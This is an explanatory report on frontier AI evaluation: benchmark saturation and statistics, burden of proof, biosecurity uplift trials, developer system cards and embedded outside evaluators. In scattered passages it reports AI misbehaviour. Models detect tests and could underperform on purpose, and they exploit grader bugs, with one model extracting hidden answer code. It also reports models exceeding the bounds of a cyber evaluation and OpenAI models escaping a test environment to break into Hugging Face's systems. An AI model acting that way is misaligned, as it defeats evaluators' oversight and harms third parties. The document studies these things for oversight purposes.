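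Saturation is already affecting measurements. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR could place the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only between 5 and 66 hours, because too few tasks were hard enough to set an upper limit. An official applying a 20-hour threshold could not tell from that range alone whether the model had crossed it.

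METR had harder tasks by November, but they brought other difficulties. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation, so human performance is becoming a less useful yardstick for those tasks. Testing enough people on tasks that take days is also expensive. METR added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks may be closer to real research, but scoring them depends on human judgement, which makes agreement between graders more important.

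The human times are uncertain, partly because METR used estimates for tasks that no person completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this and other uncertainties through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. METR's trend is therefore much better evidence for a forecast than for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold set in hours.

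Equal steps on such a scale may not mean equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally*, argued more broadly that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. If so, an agency setting a threshold has to find out what models just above and just below it can do, rather than simply picking a round number.

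Grading errors can distort scores in both directions. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. If the fifty-program test had the same fault, 19 of the 34 successes would have required no work, and the model would have solved 15 of the other 31 tasks, or 48%. METR reported in June 2025 that recent models were also getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code. A reviewer can catch much of this with little effort by running a do-nothing agent and reading a sample of the successful attempts.

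Too little elicitation lowers scores. Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators record whether they tested the bare model or the finished assistant, and a reviewer should also ask for scores at several computing budgets. If the model solves 20 tasks, then 28, then 34 as the evaluator repeatedly doubles the budget, there is no reason to think 34 is its limit.

A model might also recognise a test and do worse than it could. METR's researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model has to recognise a capability test to selectively underperform in it, but the finding does not establish that models hide their abilities.

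More runs of the same test may not settle whether a model cannot do a task or is holding back, because both can produce the same failures. Mukundan and colleagues show formally that every theory of how a hidden trait relates to what an evaluator observes is compatible with exactly the same observations. The evaluator therefore needs a different kind of evidence. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist. METR concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review works only if the reasoning is informative, and the checklist works only if the developer answers accurately. The review may be getting weaker as a check. In April 2026, METR found that a little extra training raised models' ability to control what they write in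 their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks, which is still low.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model finds a serious flaw in real software and a person confirms it, the model can find at least one such flaw. If it finds none, it may still be able to, because the elicitation may have been weak or the model may have held back.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test brings out the ability in 60% of models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 1% of those that don't. If the model succeeds on the test, the probability that it has the ability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.01), or about 98%. If it fails, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.99), or about 29%, which is lower than 50% but still too high to rule the ability out.

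A success loses its advantage as evidence if the test is careless. With leaked answers or a faulty grader, the false-alarm rate might be 30%, and a success would then raise the probability only to 67%. A failure can also be strong evidence. If the test brings out the ability 95% of the time and false alarms stay at 1%, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%. But the 95% is a guess until it is checked, so an evaluator who wants a failure to count should show that the same procedure brings out the ability in models already known to have it.

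### Thirty-four out of fifty

Even a fair test with a perfect grader leaves sampling error. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and the model solves 34 of the 50 tasks, or 68%. The standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50), or about 6.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 55% to 81%. The model's true success rate could plausibly be well below the threshold or well above it.

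For a margin of 3 points, the evaluator would need 1.96² × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.03², or about 930 independent tasks. That still wouldn't settle this case, because a score of 68% could then be as high as 71%. Excluding 70% would take a margin under 2 points, which requires about 2,100 tasks. Many evaluations are far smaller. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that in 2025 the best models fell in the range of one- to four-hour tasks, where METR had only 14 tasks. With 14 tasks, the margin around a score of 50% is about 26 points.

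Whether the tasks are independent also matters. If the fifty flaws came from ten programs, five in each, a model that could analyze one program well might find most of its flaws. With a correlation of 0.5 between flaws in the same program, the fifty tasks would provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 46% to 90%.

The right interval depends on what the threshold covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guidance on this question, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. An interval based on the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for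 benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*. If a rule applies only to these fifty programs, the model's 68% is below the threshold, apart from variation between runs. A regulator who cares about all the software in the country needs the wider interval. Running each task many times can narrow that interval somewhat, but can't replace a larger sample of tasks.

Keller and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, but answered individual questions less consistently in one group. For a dangerous ability, this consistency could matter more than the average score, because retrying helps an inconsistent model but not one that always fails the same tasks.

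NIST's advice remains voluntary. In early 2026 it sought comments on a draft, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, the draft tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to limit their claims to what a benchmark covers. NIST's risk-management playbook already distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, but NIST acknowledged that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid.

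### Who has to prove what

The score of 34 leads to opposite decisions under different burdens of proof, because its interval, 55% to 81%, includes 70%. The agency cannot restrict the model if it must first prove that the model is above 70%, and the developer cannot release the model if it must first prove that the model is below 70%. By the same formula, the agency would need at least 41 successes to prove its case, and the developer would need 28 or fewer. For any score from 29 to 40, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

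Each rule makes one kind of error common. If a model's true rate is 80%, clearly above the threshold, an agency that has to prove danger with a fifty-task test would fail to prove it more than half the time. If the true rate is 60%, a developer that has to prove safety with the same test would fail about two times in three, and a model that should have passed would stay off the market. A larger test reduces both errors. With 500 tasks, the developer of the 60% model would almost always succeed. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for better tests when the burden of proof is on them, but they benefit from tests that are unlikely to detect danger when it is on the agency.

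The 95% level is a convention that doesn't reflect how bad each error would be. A simple alternative is to restrict the model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from holding back a harmless model and M is the harm from releasing a dangerous one. If M is nine times F, the threshold is 10%. The hard part is agreeing on F and M, which are political judgements. Elicitation also makes safety harder to prove than danger. The interval from 55% to 81% describes performance with the evaluator's tools and effort, and a better-equipped attacker might do better than 81%. A developer must rule this out to prove safety, but an agency that has established danger can usually ignore it.

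Mukundan and colleagues would place the burden on whoever relies on the claim. This works for an employer who calls an applicant lazy, but in a release dispute the developer relies on the claim that the model is safe and the agency on the claim that it is dangerous, so a legislature still has to choose which side bears the burden. The MONITOR Act would put it mainly on the developer, and Anthropic's draft bill would put it on the government.

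### Acting on what the evidence supports

A sceptical official could object that no current evaluation would pass all these checks. If agencies waited for one that did, they would block every model, or block none where the law lets developers release by default. The objection is strongest for capabilities that improve quickly, because a test that takes a year to validate may be saturated by the time it is ready.

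Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case", a written argument that states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the assumptions that could undermine it and the uses it supports. An assessor can reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, it has to be rewritten or withdrawn. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient, the institution gathers more, narrows the use or does not rely on the claim. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the institution may rely on the claim for that use alone, with monitoring and enforceable restrictions. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution stops relying on it and reconsiders past decisions. The standard is demanding but achievable, and their example is software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and doctors' diagnoses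 provide a reference. Even there, the evidence supports using the software for detection but not for automatic treatment.

When several explanations remain credible, they advise asking whether the same action would be justified under each. This helps with the 34 tasks. Whether the true rate is 55% or 81%, a developer could reasonably give the model to vetted security firms, monitor their use and run a larger test. The weak score still rules out the extreme decisions, because an unrestricted launch is hard to defend at 81% and a permanent ban is hard to defend at 55%.

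Limited reliance isn't always possible. A company can narrow access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so publishing weights calls for stronger evidence beforehand. Temporary limits can also last indefinitely if nobody has a duty to collect better evidence. Mukundan and colleagues want each case to specify what would trigger a new assessment, such as a new version of the model, and who can suspend its use. They acknowledge that the validity case is a proposal, and that nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach the same findings from the same evidence.

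## Controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show whether o3 could help a beginner do laboratory work they could not do without it, as a senior author on the largest public trial of that question pointed out in a post for METR (2026). Evaluators running a benchmark ask well-phrased questions and know the right answers, whereas a beginner may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer, or follow correct advice clumsily.

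In an uplift trial, researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and ideally have graders score the results without knowing who used the model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The group without the model can usually search the internet, because a real attacker could.

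### Absolute and relative uplift

Absolute uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Relative uplift is the first rate divided by the second. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 novices would succeed at some harmful task with the internet alone, and 5 in 1,000 with the model. The relative uplift is 5×, but the absolute uplift is only 0.4 percentage points. If the same model raises the success rate of trained biologists from 40% to 60%, the relative uplift is only 1.5×, but the absolute uplift is 20 percentage points. A threshold of 5× would flag the help to novices but not the help to biologists, and a threshold of 10 percentage points would do the opposite. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try. Ten thousand novices would produce 40 extra successes and fifty biologists would produce 10, but a trial can't measure how many people would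 try.

Rare success also makes the ratio hard to measure. A trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 to 5 in 1,000. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined. Researchers therefore tend to score partial progress or written plans, so the ratio compares average marks rather than success rates. Doubling someone's mark on a plan does not necessarily double their chance of carrying it out.

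The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of expertise. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest gain could matter more when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

### The first trials

OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 in January 2024, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 had already been on sale for ten months, so the trial could not have affected its release.

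The same year, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists the result as no significant uplift, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. RAND's participants used models with their ordinary safeguards and ran into refusals, so the result reflects the safeguards as well as the models' capabilities. OpenAI, by contrast, had given its experts a less restricted version.

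### The trial behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards

The clearest case of a trial affecting a release is that of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025. In its system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic described groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% ± 13% in the internet-only group, 42% ± 11% in the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% in the group with Opus 4. That made the relative uplift 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every plan contained critical failures.

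Based on its own threat analysis, Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5× or more, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8× threshold to rule out danger. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter tier of safeguards. It did not apply that tier to Sonnet 4.

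The caution was reasonable given the sample. The card does not define the ± figures or say that Anthropic assigned people at random. If ±13 is the standard deviation among about nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio is 1.8 to 3.6. If ±13 is already a 95% margin, the interval is 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8.

No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5× uplift in this trial, because the comparison group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, 0.8 was also impossible, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. Evaluators who set this kind of threshold have to account for how well people do without the model, which they may not know until the trial is over.

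Anthropic had other evidence besides the trial, which its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Specialists who questioned the model had found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and Opus 4 exceeded a threshold on one automated virology task. Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It said it acted once it could no longer confidently rule out the danger, which effectively placed the burden of proof on itself.

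Few developers had comparable evidence at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the physical work that a written plan leaves out, in a study for the research organisation Active Site. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to complete harmless tasks that stood in for producing a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not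 know which group each sample came from.

Four people with the models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. The absolute difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −9 to 6 points under the normal approximation.

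The result of Hong and colleagues' trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference. When planning the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with the models did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, although the difference just missed statistical significance. It also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.42× for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

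Active Site's 2.62 can't be read as safely below Anthropic's 2.8, because Anthropic's ratio compared scores on written plans, while Active Site's compared success rates at the lab bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing different kinds of study in this way.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

A second trial of novices, published in the same month, found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants spent up to 13 hours on biology questions and computer-based tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and often matched or beat experts, but they did worse than the models working alone.

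One explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task and can't easily get from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not help novices much until the models can also show people what to do or control laboratory equipment.

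But the models also often gave incorrect advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they analysed the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They also found that newer models were more accurate. Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Repeating the trial with current models could settle this, but checking the transcripts can't, because a novice might mishandle correct advice too.

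Participants' skill at using the models also matters. Everyone in the Active Site trial received four hours of training, but 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for advice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence against the idea that more use alone would have helped. A determined attacker might still get more out of a model than a paid student does.

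### Small trials of newer models

Anthropic's 2026 trials used newer models and more qualified people, but the groups were small. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a difficult virology protocol, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each one contained. The 12 people with the model averaged 4.3 failures, and Anthropic called their protocols significantly better than those of the six with only the internet. Ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided it would consider a mean below 1.8, or 10% of the possible failures, notable. The model working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs, so the biologists again seem to have added little, and in such cases a written trial can come close to being a benchmark of the model alone.

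In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. Its chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. With only three people, one unusually good or bad performer can skew the comparison group's results. The biology trial had five three-person teams and no reported comparison team. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

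Anthropic was most worried by the result of an exercise in which biologists worked with AI specialists to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outscored all three teams with plant disease specialists, which suggested that the model could replace scarce expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to but still below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, partly because the model was weak at generating new ideas. It released Fable 5 with additional restrictions on advanced biology. In September, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With so few teams, either ranking could be due to chance. Neither exercise measured uplift directly, because all the teams had the model.

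### The choice of comparison

According to its April card, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. In November, Reflection, another AI developer, chose another model as its baseline. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared ten users of its Beam model with ten users of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and had no group without a model. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups, so a few people accounted for the whole difference. Reflection used the trial as one input when it assessed the risk of release.

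Comparing a model with its rivals shows how much its release would add to the existing danger. A company can sensibly base its release decision on this comparison, since withholding Beam would do little good if attackers could use Kimi K3 instead. But if each of five successive models gave attackers a 1.25× uplift over the last, the combined uplift would be about 3×, even though no single comparison would look alarming. A regulator responsible for the whole market therefore also needs to compare each model with the older baseline.

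Neither baseline shows how much uplift is too much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of 5× uplift in a trial like Active Site's with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is one of the few attempts to connect a trial result to harm, but it relies on the forecasters' judgement. Before the Active Site trial, experts and forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did.

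### Who pays, and how long it takes

Anthropic designed its own trials, chose the thresholds and decided what the results meant for its products. Developers also control much of what they report. Active Site's trial was more independent, although one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues said the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Advance registration and blind grading also made it harder to bias the result.

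Independent, realistic trials take a long time. Active Site's participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared the following February, when the companies had newer models on the market. Anthropic wrote in its September card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. These trials also concern biology and chemistry, while Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. Even if the order covered biology, its 30-day access period would be too short for an eight-week laboratory trial, let alone the analysis. An agency would have to rely on a trial of an older model and use quicker tests to judge how much the new one had improved.

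## Developers' test reports and the outside evaluators who check them

An agency with thirty days to examine a model has to rely mostly on documents written by the developer. These include system cards, which each cover one model, and safety frameworks, which are company policies that set thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and promised stronger protections as its models became more capable. Such a policy helps a regulator because the company commits to a threshold before it sees a model's score. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it, and Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026.

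Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI's external testing but wanted the thresholds in its framework to be measurable and enforceable from outside. They also wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override its Safety Advisory Group. As long as leaders have that power, a regulator can learn from the framework only what staff are likely to recommend, which may differ from what the company does.

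### What a reader can check in a system card

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the virology trial, which compared biologists working with and without the model. A reader can compare the result with the level Anthropic had set, see how small the groups were and object to the 2023 baseline. A virologist can also dispute whether writing one protocol is a fair stand-in for making a weapon.

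The reader has to trust Anthropic about the rest. Anthropic picked the protocol, and the model might have helped more under a different one. Outsiders can't tell how much effort went into elicitation, or whether staff ran another version of the trial and left it out because they disliked the result. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but the card would look the same if it had.

A test report can be seriously misleading even if every number in it is correct, because the developer may have left out other runs. Suppose a model is over the threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring under it by luck on any one version of a test. A developer that runs five independent versions and reports only the lowest score has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of publishing a score under the threshold. Registering the tests in advance, as Active Site did for the main outcome of its laboratory trial, would make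 this much harder.

Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A system card that gave only the first figure would have been accurate, but a regulator with a 50-hour threshold would have had no reason to look further.

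METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

### Why developers still do most of the testing

The case for developer testing rests on access and knowledge, and it has probably grown stronger as models have become agents. Many earlier evaluations only prompted a model as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An agent also needs tools, permissions and software to run it, and the people who built these know best how to get good performance from the agent. OpenAI had to give METR a set-up guide for outside assessors before the GPT-5.6 Sol tests.

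Regulators mostly rely on companies' own tests, partly because companies have most of the AI experts and computing power. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, put the private sector's share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80%, and the share of new AI PhDs who go straight into the private sector at nearly 70%. Hatheway concluded that the public shouldn't rely on the companies' tests.

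Outside testing also creates security risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two external testing partners in which its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Some of these evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Attackers also stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

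However, the developer has a conflict of interest, which can bias a test even if nobody lies. Staff may look hard for bugs in the grader when a score is alarmingly high, but stop improving the elicitation when a score is comfortably low.

The conflict also affects which incidents become public. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents of its own. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Freedman has an interest in this argument as the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, but it is hard to dispute. An agency can't treat a clean incident record as evidence of safety if the developer decides what goes into it.

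An outsider can check a developer's reasoning as well as its scores. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted from its own research that people rarely answer such surveys accurately. The conclusion could still be true, but a regulator who had read only Anthropic's report would have overrated the evidence for it.

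### What an outside evaluator gets to see

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was a typical outside evaluation. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through an API, which lets software send requests to a model remotely. OpenAI also gave METR answers to a questionnaire and the model's raw written reasoning.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. OpenAI and METR informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR said the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

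The level of access determines what an evaluator can verify. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 34 tasks in the fifty-program test. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs can rerun the test to see whether it gets the same score, although refusals may hide some of the model's ability. Access to a version without safeguards removes that problem, and access to the raw reasoning may show whether the model recognised the test. With access to the training data, the evaluator can search it for the fifty flaws. Only employee-like access, which covers staff, logs and live systems, would let the evaluator look for runs missing from the system card and confirm that the company released the version it tested.

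Evaluators also need to keep their test questions hidden from the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic said it gave outside evaluators a connection that doesn't store their test content. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The pilot comes from AVERI, an auditing research institute that a former head of policy research at OpenAI launched in January.

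Time is often the tighter limit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from the incomplete set.

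Charnock, Williams and colleagues noted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that even after six days the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far too much material for a few people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, quoted the remark in a critical article, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

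More days of testing would not fix the underlying science. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a single model to a system of several agents adds sources of variation.

### Who is able to evaluate at all

Evaluators need computing power, money and permission to test a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who controls these, and distinguished two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

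The researchers applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers often contributed data, languages and test tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure. The study rated projects with design authority but no infrastructure authority as partially independent at most. This result follows partly from the method, which treats the ability to run and repeat a test as a condition of independence. The result is more useful as a description of how common the problem is among the visible projects.

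The researchers found the same split when they coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test of AI agents and translated data into Kiswahili, and its staff co-authored the report, but there is no record that it ran a model. The researchers worked from published documents, so the institute may have been able to run one. But a government that has only written questions for another institute's test would find it hard to check a score that a developer disputes.

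Richer countries face the shortage too. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found that there are few qualified evaluators, and that they often move in the same professional and social circles as the staff of the companies they assess and hold similar views of AI risk. People who think alike tend to look for the same dangers, so a second opinion from within these circles adds less than it appears to.

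### Evaluators inside the companies

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. These results are strong evidence that outsiders with deep access find problems that a developer's own staff miss.

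Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to make such access permanent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

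On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. One of their minimum conditions was that the evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture doesn't appear to meet this condition, because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic announced then that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. Even an honest evaluator at Accenture would know that a damaging report could hurt the firm's much larger business with Anthropic.

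METR has fewer financial conflicts of interest. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But an evaluator that refuses a company's money can still have friends there or share its opinions, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

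### The dispute over publishing

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

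Details of how a company trains a model are valuable to competitors, and some would help attackers. But an evaluator may need the same details to justify a conclusion about risk. If the company can remove this evidence from the evaluator's report and leave the conclusion, readers have to trust the evaluator much as they previously had to trust the developer.

Anthropic published terms on 15 October under which six METR employees would have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. They would not see customer data or privileged legal communications, and would usually not see the models' architecture, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices without a veto. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can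 say publicly if it considers them excessive.

These are good terms for METR, but Anthropic does not offer them to everyone. It told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to evaluating its models. Evaluators with the least reputation to protect them therefore get the least freedom, and they may also be the most eager for a second contract. A team of six is also small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and predicted that METR would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents.

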